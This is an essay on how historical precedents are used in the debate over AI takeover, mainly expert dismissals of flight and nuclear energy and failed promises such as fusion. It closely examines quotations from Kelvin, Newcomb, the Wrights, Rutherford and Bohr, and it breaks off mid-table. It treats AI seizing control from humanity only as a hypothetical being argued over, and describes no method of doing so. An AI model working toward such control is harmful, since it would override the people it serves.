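# Failed Dismissals and Failed Promises: Historical Technology Precedents in the AI Takeover Debate

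## What are the two kinds of precedent, and who cites them about AI takeover?

AI takeover is a hypothetical event in which artificial intelligence systems gain control over humanity's future against people's will, whether or not people survive. Most accounts of how it might happen start from superhuman AI, which many writers call superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms the best people at nearly all intellectual tasks. A looser term, artificial general intelligence (AGI), refers to AI that matches or surpasses people across a wide range of tasks. Nobody has observed a takeover, and superhuman AI in this sense does not yet exist, so people who argue about either often turn to the history of other technologies.

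People debating AI takeover cite two kinds of historical precedent. In a failed dismissal, experts called a technology impossible or remote, and it then arrived. The usual examples are powered flight, nuclear energy and computers that beat the best human players at the board game Go. In a failed promise, advocates predicted a technology that never arrived, or that came much later or on a much smaller scale than they had said. The usual examples are fusion power, flying cars and nanotechnology. People who take AI takeover seriously tend to cite failed dismissals, and sceptics tend to cite failed promises.

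A builder can forecast whether a bridge will run over budget from the drawings, the soil and the price of steel. Forecasters call this the inside view, because it relies on the particular causes and details of the case. She can also take the outside view and look up how the last fifty comparable bridges went. Those fifty bridges are her reference class, the set of past cases to which she compares the new one. If thirty of them ran over budget, the base rate of overruns (the share of the class with that outcome) is 60%. Both arguments from precedent take the outside view of superhuman AI, but they use different reference classes.

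### The argument from failed dismissals

The science writer Arthur C. Clarke gave this argument its classic form in *Profiles of the Future* (1962), in a chapter that Fabius Maximus' *Arthur C. Clarke* (2017) reprints in abridged form. Clarke divided bad predictions into failures of nerve and failures of imagination. In a "failure of nerve", the facts that show a thing to be possible are already available, but the expert refuses to accept what they imply. Clarke's example was the astronomer Simon Newcomb, who "proved" flight impossible when the basic facts of aeronautics were already in print. In a "failure of imagination", the expert reasons correctly from everything known but doesn't allow for a decisive fact that is still undiscovered. The philosopher Auguste Comte wrote in 1835 that we could never learn what the stars consist of, but within decades astronomers were finding out with the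 spectroscope. Clarke put the physicist Ernest Rutherford, who made fun of atomic power, under the same heading because Rutherford had not anticipated a nuclear reaction that releases more energy than it takes to start.

The distinction matters for AI because the two failures have different remedies. If present methods are enough for superhuman AI, a sceptic's mistake is a failure of nerve, which a closer look at published results could correct. If superhuman AI needs an idea that nobody has had yet, published results can't settle the matter, and forecasters can only allow for surprise. Clarke thought that such breakthroughs can never be anticipated, and that no picture of the future is valid if it ignores them. His view undermines advocates' timetables about as much as sceptics' denials.

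From these cases Clarke drew the first of his three laws, that a distinguished but elderly scientist is almost certainly right when he calls something possible and "very probably wrong" when he calls something impossible. The second law is that the only way to find the limits of the possible is to go a little past them. The third, which matters below, is that sufficiently advanced technology is indistinguishable from magic. Clarke was partly joking, since he counted physicists as elderly from the age of thirty. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2020), also "only half-joking", applied the first law to Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and author of the leading AI textbook, who holds that superhuman AI is possible.

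Read literally, Clarke's first law is a claim about frequency, but he supported it with examples rather than a count. He added that too much imagination is much rarer than too little. But the over-imaginative people he named include Roger Bacon, who described flying machines in the thirteenth century, and Charles Babbage, who designed a mechanical computer in the nineteenth and could not finish it. Both were eventually right, and a sample of people whose ideas later worked will include few who imagined too much.

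In 2017, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about superhuman AI for two decades, cited failed dismissals to argue against waiting for a clear sign that AGI is near before preparing for it. He compared such a sign to a fire alarm. Smoke under a door is ambiguous, and people hesitate to react to it for fear of looking foolish, whereas an alarm makes it socially safe for everyone to leave at once. He expected no fire alarm for AGI. Even the people who build a technology often think it is decades away a few years before they succeed, as Wilbur Wright did when he told his brother in 1901 that flight was fifty years off. Yudkowsky took "fifty years" to mean roughly "I don't see how to do this", a state of mind that feels the same whether the technology is fifty years away or two.

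Yudkowsky had further reasons to think most experts are even worse placed than the Wrights were. A technology arrives when the best-informed team works out how to build it, so we can learn little about the date from what an average researcher knows. Experts also tend to judge difficulty by the tools they have, while whoever finally succeeds will have better ones. Yudkowsky described asking a panel of well-known AI researchers, most of whom agreed that AGI was very far off, to name the least impressive feat that they were very confident nobody could achieve within two years. After a silence, he got two tentative answers. This is only his recollection of a single panel, but the challenge seems fair, because anyone who can rule things out for decades should find it easy to do so for two years. Yudkowsky did not claim that technologies predicted to be fifty years away usually arrive in two. People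 also said that flight was decades away when it was.

The philosopher Toby Ord is even more careful in *The Precipice* (2020), his book on threats to humanity's survival. The online notes *Existential risks* reproduce the passage in which he discusses Rutherford, Wright and the physicist Enrico Fermi, who called a nuclear chain reaction a "remote possibility" four years before he oversaw the first reactor. Ord concedes that scientists have also declared many technologies imminent that came decades later, in a different form, or never. He claims only that technology can easily come earlier than predicted, not that it usually does. He concludes that an eminent scientist's denial is a good reason to doubt a technology, but that we should not stake our lives on the technology's failure because of it. One could accept all of that and still think superhuman AI unlikely this century. Even *Failures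 in technology forecasting?*, a reply that finds Ord's and Yudkowsky's cases weaker than the two suggest, grants that the Rutherford story is some evidence for their view.

Russell reasons similarly. *Of myths and moonshine* (2014) takes "moonshine" from Rutherford, who used the word to dismiss the hope of atomic power. In an October 2019 article, *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*, Russell criticized a report from AI100, a long-running study of AI based at Stanford, for stating that superhuman robots were probably not even possible. He compared this to leading cancer biologists announcing that they had always known there would never be a cure. He wrote that we cannot insure against catastrophe "simply by betting against human ingenuity". The insurance comparison fits because people insure against things that probably will not happen. He also gives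 the example of an asteroid due in 2069, which nobody would ignore until 2068.

Yudkowsky returned to the theme with Nate Soares in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), where they take no position on when superhuman AI will arrive. In *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?*, part of the book's online supplement, they observe that the physicist Leo Szilard, who helped warn the US government about nuclear weapons in 1939, could not have said that the first test was six years away. Not knowing when a technology will arrive is different from knowing that it is far off. They are equally skeptical of people who claim to know that superhuman AI is imminent. Their belief that it would be lethal rests on separate arguments about what such systems would want, which don't depend on the examples of Szilard and the Wrights.

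What these writers have in common is a weak version of the argument, weak in that it concludes only that nobody should be certain:

1. Experts have several times called a technology impossible or remote shortly before it arrived.
2. Those experts knew their fields as well as anyone alive.
3. Experts who now call superhuman AI impossible or remote have no clearly better method of telling.
4. Therefore their denials do not justify certainty that superhuman AI will not arrive, or will not arrive soon.

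Clarke's first law would license a strong version, which concludes that the other side is probably wrong:

1. When experts call a technology impossible or remote, it usually arrives, and sooner than they expect.
2. Some experts now call superhuman AI impossible or remote.
3. Nothing important separates their denials from the earlier ones.
4. Therefore they are probably wrong, and superhuman AI will probably arrive sooner than they expect.

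Neither Ord nor Yudkowsky asserts the first premise of the strong version, and both say things that count against it. They don't need it because they add the premise that if a mistake could be irreversible, a modest probability justifies preparing. A critic then has to show that the probability is lower than that, or that there is nothing definite to prepare for.

### The argument from failed promises

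The roboticist Rodney Brooks also starts from Clarke, but from his third law. Brooks (2017) listed seven mistakes people make in predicting AI and called one of them "Imagining Magic". He imagines handing an iPhone to Isaac Newton, who sees it glow, play films and church music, display his own annotated *Principia* and do arithmetic at enormous speed. Newton has no idea how it works, so he cannot tell what its limits are. He might suppose that it will run forever, as a prism does, because he knows nothing of batteries, or wonder whether it turns lead into gold.

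Brooks thinks we are all in Newton's position when we consider a technology far enough beyond our own. If we do not understand how it would work, we do not know its limits, so claims about its powers become unfalsifiable. Brooks reports that when he doubts whether AGI is something to fear, people tell him that he does not understand how powerful it will be, which he says "is not an argument."

Brooks aims this charge at the alleged powers of future AI, which makes it more relevant to takeover than most talk of precedents. He grants that AGI is possible in principle, though he thinks people may not be clever enough to build it. He also admits that Clarke's first law should make him wary, because he expects AI to advance much more slowly than others do. Some of his supporting evidence is out of date. He wrote in 2017 that no program could understand a page of code as well as a student one month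 into a first programming course. That has long been untrue, but his point about magic does not depend on it.

Brooks's own example shows a weakness in his argument. He also asks whether Newton would guess that the device could connect him at once to people anywhere in the world, and presumably Newton would not. People who don't know a technology's limits can underestimate it as well as overestimate it, so their ignorance cannot support a confident denial any more than a confident warning. When Brooks adds that nothing in the universe is without limit, he comes close to an argument that Russell listed among those hardly worth refuting: no physical quantity can be infinite, so worries about superhuman AI are overblown. A takeover would require more capability than people have, but far less than infinite capability. Still, a person who predicts takeover should give some account of what the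 AI could and could not do, and Brooks is right to reject "you don't understand how powerful it will be" as a substitute.

The computer scientist and writer Cal Newport instead puts the burden of proof on those who predict superhuman AI. In *Why Are We Talking About Superintelligence?*, a response to an interview Yudkowsky gave about the 2025 book, he imagines an hour-long talk at a bioethics conference on the best fences for containing a cloned Tyrannosaurus. The audience would interrupt to ask why anyone expects cloned dinosaurs soon, and would laugh at a speaker who could offer only extrapolation and a feeling that genetics is moving fast. Newport sees the same gap in talk of superhuman AI. Advocates of the idea, he writes, spent years asking what would happen *if* it existed, then switched to *when* after ChatGPT appeared, without having shown how anyone would build it.

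In a comment on the essay, a reader who works on AI safety changed the details of the story. The reader argued that if tens of thousands of experts were spending billions of dollars on cloning a Tyrannosaurus, and some founders of the field warned that success might cause human extinction, then talks about fences would be reasonable. Another commenter agreed with Newport about the forecasts, repeating the old joke that fusion reactors are always fifteen years away. The reply about fences seems stronger, but heavy spending shows only that people are trying, and people have tried hard at fusion too.

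Newport also cited inside-view evidence, writing that the best coding models at the time struggled to produce much beyond basic demonstrations. That is no longer true, as AI agents now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Newport keeps his conclusion in a later essay, *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*. He argues that nobody knows how to create superintelligent machines or whether they are possible, that larger language models will not be nearly enough, and that the idea of AI improving itself into superintelligence is a trope futurists have peddled since the 1960s. The age of the idea should not count for much, since Bacon described flying machines more than six hundred years before the Wrights flew.

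The fullest comparison with fusion comes from one of fusion's supporters, Cole Donovan, a former official in the White House science office. He sees the same elements in the promises about superintelligence: a coming revolution, a claim to be close to it, and a utopia one round of investment away. *What Happens When 'Superintelligence' Doesn't Appear in a Few Months?* (Donovan, 2025) complains that such promises often depend on claiming that the hardest problems need not be solved before the next stage, and so draw money away from the engineering that would solve them. But Donovan also thinks superintelligence differs from fusion, nanotechnology and quantum computing, because those fields have clear goals, whereas nobody has settled how to measure a superintelligence. He regards the pursuit of it as more a political project than a technical one. This makes his criticism harsher but weakens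 his precedent, since fusion's record is a poorer guide to superhuman AI if the two are less alike.

The weak version of the argument from failed promises runs as follows:

1. Advocates have several times predicted a transforming technology with great confidence, and it did not arrive, or came far later or smaller than they had promised.
2. Those advocates included capable experts, and they attracted serious money.
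3. The people who now predict superhuman AI do not yet know how to build it or what its limits would be.
4. Therefore their confidence, expertise and funding do not justify certainty that it will arrive, or that it would have the powers they describe.

The strong version again needs a claim about what usually happens:

1. When advocates promise a transforming technology that nobody yet knows how to build, it usually fails to arrive on time or at the promised scale.
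2. Superhuman AI is a promise of that sort.
3. Nothing important separates it from the earlier promises.
4. Therefore the people who predict it are probably wrong about when it will come or what it could do, and fear of takeover by it is probably misplaced.

Brooks's point about magic supports only the weak version, but Newport's "fairy tale" claim needs either the strong version or inside-view evidence about what language models lack.

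A person could reasonably hold both weak conclusions. The strong conclusions conflict, and each depends on a first premise about base rates that no list of striking cases can establish.

### A dispute about history

In *Making AI Inevitable*, the political scientists Fisher and Severini (2025) argue that much of the AI debate is a disagreement about how technology changes over time, and that technical knowledge does less to resolve it than people assume. They begin with the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement on extinction risk, which the UN Secretary-General treated as a warning from "scientists and experts", although experts are deeply divided. They ask only why people disagree about whether AI will transform society at all, and set aside whether its effects would be good or bad.

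Fisher and Severini describe two camps. "Transformationalists" believe that AGI is approaching and will profoundly change society, while "skeptics" doubt that AI can or will do this. They also divide each camp into weak and strong, but on a different basis from the division above. Strong transformationalists, such as the inventor Ray Kurzweil, think the change is inevitable, while weak ones, such as the philosopher Nick Bostrom, think it is likely. Weak skeptics accept long-range forecasting but fit different curves to the past. Strong skeptics doubt that anyone can usefully forecast so far ahead.

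According to Fisher and Severini, three questions divide the camps: whether non-biological intelligence is possible and recognisable, how far ahead it makes sense to predict, and whether innovation will accelerate, hold steady or stall. Innovation speeds up if each invention makes the next one easier, and slows down if problems get harder faster than new ideas appear. Fisher and Severini think none of the answers to these three questions can be scientifically proven.

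That is too strong for at least some of the historical models, which make testable predictions. One of their own examples is the forecaster Theodore Modis, a long-standing opponent of Kurzweil, who holds that growth under competition follows an S-shaped curve and levels off. In 2005 he fitted such a curve to internet use and expected it to settle at around 72%. In the United States it is now about 92% and still rising.

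Fisher and Severini conclude that transformationalists carry the heavier burden, because they must defend machine intelligence, a stable pattern in history and continuing exponential progress. This seems right about Kurzweil, but it doesn't apply to Ord's argument that experts have ruled things out too soon before and could be doing so again, because that argument doesn't depend on a theory of exponential growth.

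## What did experts say about flight before 1903?

Balloons had carried people since 1783, so scientists who dismissed flight in the 1890s meant heavier-than-air flight, in which a machine stays up only by driving wings through the air. According to Ord, the list of eminent scientists who thought this was impossible or decades away has become a cliché. In *Failures in technology forecasting?*, Michael Aird checked the first and last quotations on a list that Yudkowsky had cited. He found support for the first but only unsourced repetitions of the last, and he suspected that many of the others might be apocryphal too. The most famous quotation of this kind seems to be apocryphal.

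### Kelvin, Le Conte and the *New York Times*

Collections of bad predictions often credit the physicist Lord Kelvin with saying "heavier-than-air flying machines are impossible". MacTutor, an online history of mathematics, still lists the line and dates it to 1895. Today in Science History's *Baron William Thomson Kelvin Quotes* classes it as a misquotation with no known authentic source.

In a short letter dated 8 December 1896, Kelvin declined to join the Aeronautical Society, saying he had "not the smallest molecule of faith" in any aerial navigation except ballooning and expected nothing good from the trials he had heard about. He was replying to Baden Baden-Powell, a British officer who had lifted men into the air with kites and had just become the society's secretary. The society was close to collapse, and Baden-Powell was asking leading scientists to join. Pritchard recounts in *Major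 B. F. S. Baden-Powell, Honorary Fellow* that six of the eleven council members had resigned and the society had about five pounds left.

Kelvin's genuine letter is nearly as dismissive as the fake quotation, and the Wrights flew seven years later. But he was turning down a membership, not publishing a forecast, and he gave no argument or date. He expressed similar doubts in a newspaper interview. A contributor to the forum discussion *What was the context of Lord Kelvin's infamous statement about flying machines?* points out that the doubts in the interview were about control. On this reading, Kelvin accepted that a man could glide but doubted that he could do it safely.

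Baden-Powell made a much better forecast in an article published in April 1897, writing that aerial navigation would "very probably" feature prominently in the next great war. But the bomber he imagined over St Paul's Cathedral was an "aerostat", a lighter-than-air craft, and Kelvin had made an exception for balloons.

The geologist Joseph Le Conte did offer an argument, in *Popular Science Monthly*, in 1888:

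1. No animal much heavier than fifty pounds can fly, although nature has had every opportunity to produce one.
2. An animal is a more efficient machine than any that people can hope to build.
3. A flying machine with its fuel and its operator must weigh at least three or four hundred pounds.
4. Therefore a true flying machine is physically impossible.

Le Conte was right about the third premise, since the Wrights' 1903 machine weighed about 750 pounds with its pilot. He could have seen at the time that the second premise was weak, because locomotives already pulled loads that no animal could move. The largest animal that can do a job is therefore a poor guide to the largest machine that can. The first premise was also wrong, because palaeontologists have since found fossils of flying reptiles that probably weighed several hundred pounds.

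The *New York Times* editorial of 9 October 1903, published 69 days before the Wrights flew, is the least like an expert's forecast. Two days before the editorial, Samuel Langley, an astronomer who ran the Smithsonian Institution, had tried to launch a full-sized flying machine from a houseboat, and it fell straight into the Potomac. The anonymous editorial writer supposed that evolution might take a thousand years to produce flight in a bird with rudimentary wings, or ten thousand if the bird had no wings. By that reasoning, mathematicians and mechanics might build a working flying machine in "from one million to ten million years".

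In the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*, Yudkowsky and Soares write that the newspaper "confidently asserted" the figure of a million years. Their endnote quotes more of the passage, which reads as a joke at Langley's expense. The editorial writer adds that someone would first have to remove "such little drawbacks and embarrassments" as the relation between the weight and strength of materials. The editorial is good evidence that journalists found flying machines ridiculous, but the writer wasn't reporting any engineer's calculations.

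### Newcomb's square-cube argument

Simon Newcomb, one of the best-known American astronomers of his day, set out his reasons at length in "The Outlook for the Flying-Machine," an essay published in the magazine *The Independent* on 22 October 1903. He included a version in *Side-lights on Astronomy and Kindred Fields* (1906). He understood that a flat surface tilted slightly upward and pushed through the air will carry any weight if it moves fast enough, but he thought the difficulty was building one large enough to carry a man.

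Newcomb's main argument starts from geometry. Doubling every dimension of a machine increases its volume, and so its weight, eightfold, but its wing area only fourfold. He imagined a toy small enough to fit in a watch-case that could fly around a room carrying one button. A copy twice as large in every dimension might carry two or three buttons, but no more than four. He asked how many times an inventor could enlarge the machine this way before it could no longer hold itself up.

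Newcomb did not give the toy's weight, but his figures fit a toy that weighs a quarter as much as its button. The answer is then three doublings, as this table shows, with every weight measured in buttons:

| Size | Weight the wings can support | Weight of the machine | Left for cargo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.25 | 0.25 | 1 |
| Doubled once | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| Doubled twice | 20 | 16 | 4 |
| Doubled three times | 80 | 128 | None |

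The table assumes that all four machines fly at the same speed, but a larger one can fly faster. Lift is proportional to wing area times the square of the speed. When a machine's dimensions double, each square foot of wing must support twice the weight, so the speed must rise by a factor of the square root of two, or about 1.41. The power needed is drag times speed. For machines of the same shape flying at the same angle, drag is a fixed fraction of weight, so the power needed for each pound also rises by a factor of about 1.41. The doubled machine weighs eight times as much, so it needs about 11.3 times the power. Newcomb estimated that an engine doubled in the same way would give more than four times the power but less than eight.

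The square-cube law is a real handicap, but its size depends on the design the inventor starts with. In May 1896 Langley flew an unmanned steam-powered model weighing about 30 pounds for more than half a mile. A 750-pound machine of the same shape would be 25 times as heavy and about 2.9 times as long, and would need about 1.7 times as much power per pound. Langley's model had an engine of roughly one horsepower, so the enlarged version would need a little over 40. By 1903 his assistant Charles Manly had built a petrol engine that produced about 50 horsepower and weighed about 200 pounds.

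Newcomb discussed only steam and electricity as sources of power, and he treated an engine's weight as more or less fixed. In *Newcomb's paper* (1999), a post to a physics mailing list, William Beaty recalled an article that called this Newcomb's main error. According to Beaty, the article's calculations also showed that after a few other corrections even an efficient steam engine would have been enough. Beaty could not identify the article, but the figures for Langley and Manly are consistent with its conclusions. The Wrights needed even less power because they had better wings and propellers. Their engine produced about 12 horsepower and weighed about 180 pounds.

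Newcomb also assumed that a large machine would be a scaled copy of a small one. Alexander Graham Bell had already objected that a builder could instead use a design that amounted to many small machines joined together. Newcomb called this "quite true" and restricted his law to machines built on the same model. He granted that ten thousand button-carrying toys might lift a man together, and asked only how anyone would combine their forces. After that concession, his law ruled out a man-carrying machine only if it was a scaled copy of a smaller one.

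Builders were already using a different design. In 1896 the civil engineer Octave Chanute tested a glider with two light wings, one above the other, braced with struts and wires like a railway bridge. This design gave a large wing area without thick, heavy wings, and the Wrights adopted it. Langley kept closer to the design of his models, and his full-sized machine failed again on 8 December 1903. He blamed the launching gear, but later engineers have mostly blamed a frame that was too weak, a problem Newcomb's law would lead us to expect in an enlarged copy.

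Landing worried Newcomb almost as much. He reasoned that a plane ten feet square would have to move at up to a few hundred feet per second to carry a man, and he asked how the pilot could stop. Slowing down would make the pilot begin to fall, and tilting the wings further would increase the resistance. Any engine breakdown, he wrote, would be "necessarily fatal".

Newcomb's argument about landing was the worst part of the essay. An airplane whose engine stops can glide. Pilots land by doing what Newcomb described, tilting the wings up near the ground so that the extra resistance slows the machine while the extra lift holds it up. Larger wings also allow lower speeds. The plane Newcomb described had 100 square feet of wing, while the Wrights' machine had about 510 and flew at roughly 45 feet per second, or 30 miles an hour. Newcomb wrote that not even the most imaginative inventor had shown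 on paper how to land, but by then the German engineer Otto Lilienthal had landed about two thousand times after gliding down from hills.

The 1906 version ends with a conclusion that critics have quoted ever since. Newcomb thought he had shown, as completely as possible for "any physical fact", that no combination of known substances, machinery and forces could carry men long distances through the air. By the time the book appeared, Wilbur Wright had flown 24 miles in one flight. After a young man flew from St. Louis to New York in a machine of metal, wood and canvas, Scientific American's *Atwood and his St. Louis-New York Flight* (1911) quoted the conclusion against Newcomb, who had died in 1909.

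Newcomb left open the possibility of human flight. In the 1903 article, as Today in Science History quotes it, he thought it "quite likely" that the twentieth century would see natural forces that could carry people between continents faster than a bird. In the book he weakened this to "not impossible". He believed that flight needed "a great discovery, not a great invention", such as a material a hundred times as strong as steel or a way to reverse gravity. Newport's claim that larger language models will not be nearly enough for superhuman AI has the same form. Such claims can be true, and Newcomb's general rule, that problems which defeated earlier generations can usually be solved only by some new means, is not silly. His mistake was to apply it to flight when already published results should have made him hesitate.

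### What people who built flying machines knew

Anyone who followed the subject in the 1890s could have seen those results. Means's ten-cent pamphlet *The Problem of Manflight* (1894) included a picture of Lilienthal in the air, drawn from a photograph of an 1893 flight. The Library of Congress exhibition *The Wrights* credits Lilienthal as the first to demonstrate that air could support a man in flight. He died after a crash in August 1896, four months before Kelvin wrote his letter, so it was reasonable to doubt that flying was safe, but after Lilienthal's flights it was unreasonable to doubt that wings could carry a man.

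Langley was making progress with engines over the same years. According to the history *Samuel Pierpoint Langley*, he reached his fifth design by 1894, failed in several tests, and reworked mainly the engines before the successful trials of May 1896. Chanute's long survey of everyone's experiments was published as a book in 1894. He thought the remaining difficulties were formidable, but that experimenters had approximately solved many of the problems, mostly since 1889. In 1902 the Wrights made between 700 and 1,000 glides in a glider they could steer and balance. Wilbur had described their earlier gliders in an engineering journal, so their work was not secret.

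This weakens one premise of the argument from failed dismissals, that the experts who were wrong knew their fields as well as anyone alive. Newcomb was an astronomer, Le Conte was a geologist, and Kelvin was a physicist who had not worked on wings. Most people who had worked on wings were hopeful, and two eminent scientists, Langley and Bell, disagreed with the skeptics. Scientists seem to have been more divided than the FAA's *A Legacy of Greatness* suggests. It describes a scientific community that was nearly certain people could not fly, and illustrates this with a line from the *Washington Post* of December 24, 1897.

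The builders' optimism proved little, since hopeful people choose to build flying machines just as they choose to build perpetual-motion machines, and inventors had been promising flight for a long time. In this case, demonstrations were a better guide than either the builders' enthusiasm or the scientists' reputations. Lilienthal had been photographed in the air and Langley's model had flown in front of witnesses, whereas nobody had photographed a working perpetual-motion machine.

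### What Wilbur Wright said in 1901

Wilbur Wright is the only commonly cited doubter who knew the field as well as anyone alive. We don't know what he said, but if we did, his remark would count for more than Kelvin's or Newcomb's.

The fifty-year version of Wilbur Wright's prediction, which Ord and Yudkowsky use, comes from a speech he gave to the Aéro-Club de France in 1908. In QuoteWise's longer version, he added that flying just two years later had shown his "impotence as a prophet" and that he had avoided all predictions since because of it. In another account, quoted on a Mississippi State University page about the 1901 glider, he recalled predicting that men would fly some day, but not "within our lifetime".

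The thousand-year version comes from Orville's memory. Fred Kelly, who wrote the brothers' authorized biography in the 1940s, says that on the way home from the 1901 tests Wilbur doubted that man would fly in a thousand years. O'Malley reproduces the passage in *It was encouraging to learn*. *Time* has since printed the remark as a direct quotation from Wilbur, and Yudkowsky and Soares give the thousand years without mentioning the fifty. The fifty-year version is better to cite because Wilbur gave it himself, only seven years after the tests.

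Aird doubts that even this version records a real forecast. Wilbur might have invented the story to make the achievement more impressive, or his memory might have changed over the years. He might also have said it once in frustration without meaning it as a prediction. Aird adds that the remark may tell us little about experts' public forecasts, since Wilbur made it privately.

One commenter replied that Aird had confirmed the quotation and then offered only speculation against the usual reading of it. Another doubted that this example was any more flawed than an average expert prediction from the twentieth century. If critics can always find a reason not to count a failed forecast as serious, no forecast will ever count against the experts. That is a good objection to explaining away every case, but it doesn't show what Wilbur meant.

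The different versions help us assess some of the possibilities Aird raises. Invention looks unlikely, because both brothers remembered a gloomy prediction from the same summer. But "fifty" and "a thousand" cannot both be right, so at least one memory changed, and a number that varies this much was probably never a considered estimate. Frustration fits the circumstances best. The brothers had glided 389 feet that August, but their wings produced much less lift than they expected from published tables. Orville said long afterwards that there was something encouraging in learning that they could not rely on their predecessors' work, because it meant that people needed more knowledge, not that flight was impossible. That autumn the brothers built a small wind tunnel and measured the lift of model wings themselves.

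If Wilbur was only venting, Yudkowsky's use of the story still works, because he never took the fifty years as a literal estimate. Ord's use is weakened more, because he presents the remark as a prediction. The remark is also poor evidence about what experts tell the public. Wilbur made it to his brother, and about a month later he lectured to engineers in Chicago about the gliders.

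## What did physicists say about nuclear energy before 1942?

The physicists who doubted nuclear energy included the people who knew most about the atomic nucleus, whereas Newcomb and Kelvin had never built a wing. Ernest Rutherford discovered the nucleus. In 1932, at his Cambridge laboratory, James Chadwick discovered the neutron, and John Cockcroft and Ernest Walton became the first to split a nucleus with a machine. Enrico Fermi led the research on how neutrons affect different elements. If these people misjudged nuclear energy a few years before the first reactor ran, their mistake is much better evidence than Newcomb's that leading experts can be wrong.

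### Rutherford's "moonshine" speech

By 1933 people had been promising atomic energy for thirty years. *Nuclear Fission* (Badash, Hodes and Tiddens, 1986) describes a 1903 newspaper claim that an ounce of radium could drive a car around the world. Radium does hold that much energy, but releases it over thousands of years, and nobody could speed up the release. In 1922 the chemist Francis Aston said that the hydrogen in a pint of water could take an ocean liner across the Atlantic and back. The biologist J. B. S. Haldane expected success eventually, but only after people had travelled to the moon. When Cockcroft and Walton split lithium, one newspaper looked forward to the abolition of manual labour. A sceptic writing in the summer of 1933 could fairly have listed atomic energy among failed promises.

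Reports differ on what Rutherford said about atomic energy at a scientific meeting in Leicester on 11 September 1933. The *New York Times* quoted him as saying that anyone who thought we could use it "with the means at present at our disposal and with our present knowledge" was talking moonshine. The London *Times* report, which the physics blog post *Advent calendar #23* (2011) reproduces, lacks that qualification, but the remark comes straight after a discussion of proton bombardment. Szilard's *Reminiscences* (1968) includes a stronger version, which its editors quote from a biography of Rutherford, in which he doubted that atomic energy would ever have commercial value. The claim in the *New York Times* was right and the one in the biography was wrong, although commercial nuclear power did not arrive until the 1950s.

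He was certainly right about proton bombardment. A nucleus is tens of thousands of times narrower than its atom, and its positive charge repels protons. Most protons lose their energy to the electrons in the target without ever hitting a nucleus. In a lecture in January 1936 Rutherford said that only about one proton in a hundred million split a lithium nucleus, which then released about 17 million electron volts. If each proton starts with one million electron volts, the sum is as follows:

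- Energy in: 100,000,000 protons × 1 million electron volts = 100 trillion electron volts.
- Energy out: 1 split nucleus × 17 million electron volts = 17 million electron volts.

The experimenter puts in about six million times as much energy as the nuclei release. The process would break even only if about one proton in seventeen hit a nucleus. Ernest Lawrence, who was building accelerators at Berkeley, told reporters that this was "purely a matter of marksmanship". But better aim could not have solved the problem, because the electrons would still have slowed the protons down.

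Other physicists besides Lawrence disagreed with Rutherford. The head of physics at New York University refused to believe that the discovery of new principles had ended. In 1934 the Soviet theorist Lev Landau said that charged particles looked hopeless, but that a neutron-induced reaction that released more neutrons would solve everything. The following year Frédéric Joliot-Curie predicted explosive nuclear chain reactions in his Nobel lecture.

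Niels Bohr, who had worked out the first successful theory of the atom's structure, took the opposite view. In January 1936 he told the Royal Danish Academy that the more physicists learned about nuclear reactions, the more remote the practical release of nuclear energy seemed. Writers on AI rarely cite this remark, but it is a better example of a failed dismissal than Rutherford's. Bohr was giving a prepared address, he had considered neutrons as well as protons, and the first reactor ran less than seven years later.

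### Szilard's idea and the discovery of fission

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled Berlin, read about Rutherford's speech in a London newspaper. In his reminiscences, he recalled waiting at a traffic light on Southampton Row and realising, as he crossed, that nuclear energy would be possible if some element split when it absorbed one neutron, and released two. A large enough mass of that element could sustain a chain reaction. Neutrons have no charge, so nuclei do not repel them and electrons do not slow them down. The reaction would also produce its own neutrons, so there would be no need to accelerate a hundred million particles for each hit.

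Ord writes that Szilard had the idea the next morning, but Szilard gave no exact date. Szilard also took Rutherford a different scheme, which used protons and alpha particles. Rutherford knew how rarely such particles hit a nucleus, and Szilard told a friend that he had been thrown out of the office. Badash and colleagues place the London walk after this visit and suggest that the visit may have turned Szilard's thoughts to neutrons.

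Szilard applied for a patent in March 1934 and later assigned the part on chain reactions to the British Admiralty to keep it secret. He still had no element that would work. He suspected beryllium, but only because physicists had published a wrong figure for the mass of helium. After more failures, he wrote to the Admiralty on 21 December 1938 to withdraw the patent.

That same month in Berlin, the chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found barium in uranium they had bombarded with neutrons. Barium atoms are little more than half as heavy as uranium atoms. Lise Meitner, Hahn's former colleague, and her nephew Otto Frisch worked out that the uranium nucleus had split in two, and that each split released about 200 million electron volts. Szilard heard the news in January and cabled London on the 26th to keep the patent alive. He had believed in the chain reaction for five years, but had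 given up on it in the same month as the discovery that made it possible. This supports Yudkowsky's claim that not seeing how to do something feels much the same whether success is near or far.

When Frisch explained fission to Bohr, Bohr struck his forehead and said they had all been fools not to see it before. Fermi's group in Rome had been splitting uranium in 1934 without realising it, and thought they were making new, heavier elements. That year the German chemist Ida Noddack suggested in print that uranium might be breaking into large fragments, but physicists ignored her. Badash and colleagues therefore overstate slightly when they say that nobody had anticipated fission because forty years of experiments had only ever chipped small pieces off heavy atoms. Rutherford could not have known about fission in 1933, so Clarke was right to call his mistake a failure of imagination. By 1936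 Bohr had less of an excuse, since the evidence already existed and only had to be read correctly.

According to one of Ord's footnotes, Rutherford's prediction was partly self-defeating because it annoyed Szilard into proving him wrong. *Failures in technology forecasting?* treats this as a reason to find the mistake less surprising. A commenter answered that if experts' denials provoke the discoveries they rule out, we should trust those denials even less. The link between Rutherford's prediction and the discovery seems too weak to support either point. Hahn and Strassmann were not looking for a chain reaction and could not have read Szilard's secret patent. Landau had described the idea of a chain reaction independently, and John Dunning of Columbia University wrote in his notebook in January 1939 that he had been considering it since the early 1930s.

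### How a chain reaction grows or dies

In an interview for Web of Stories, the physicist Edward Teller recalled the arithmetic that Szilard brought him in January 1939. If every neutron leads to two more, there are about a thousand after ten steps and a million after twenty. A real pile of uranium does much worse. Each fission releases about 2.5 neutrons on average, but some escape from the pile, and others disappear into impurities or into uranium nuclei that do not split. What matters is the multiplication factor, the average number of neutrons from each fission that go on to cause another. If a pile starts with 1,000 neutrons and has a factor *k*, the number after *n* generations is 1,000 × *k*ⁿ:

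| Generations | *k* = 0.99 | *k* = 1.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 100 | 366 | 2,705 |
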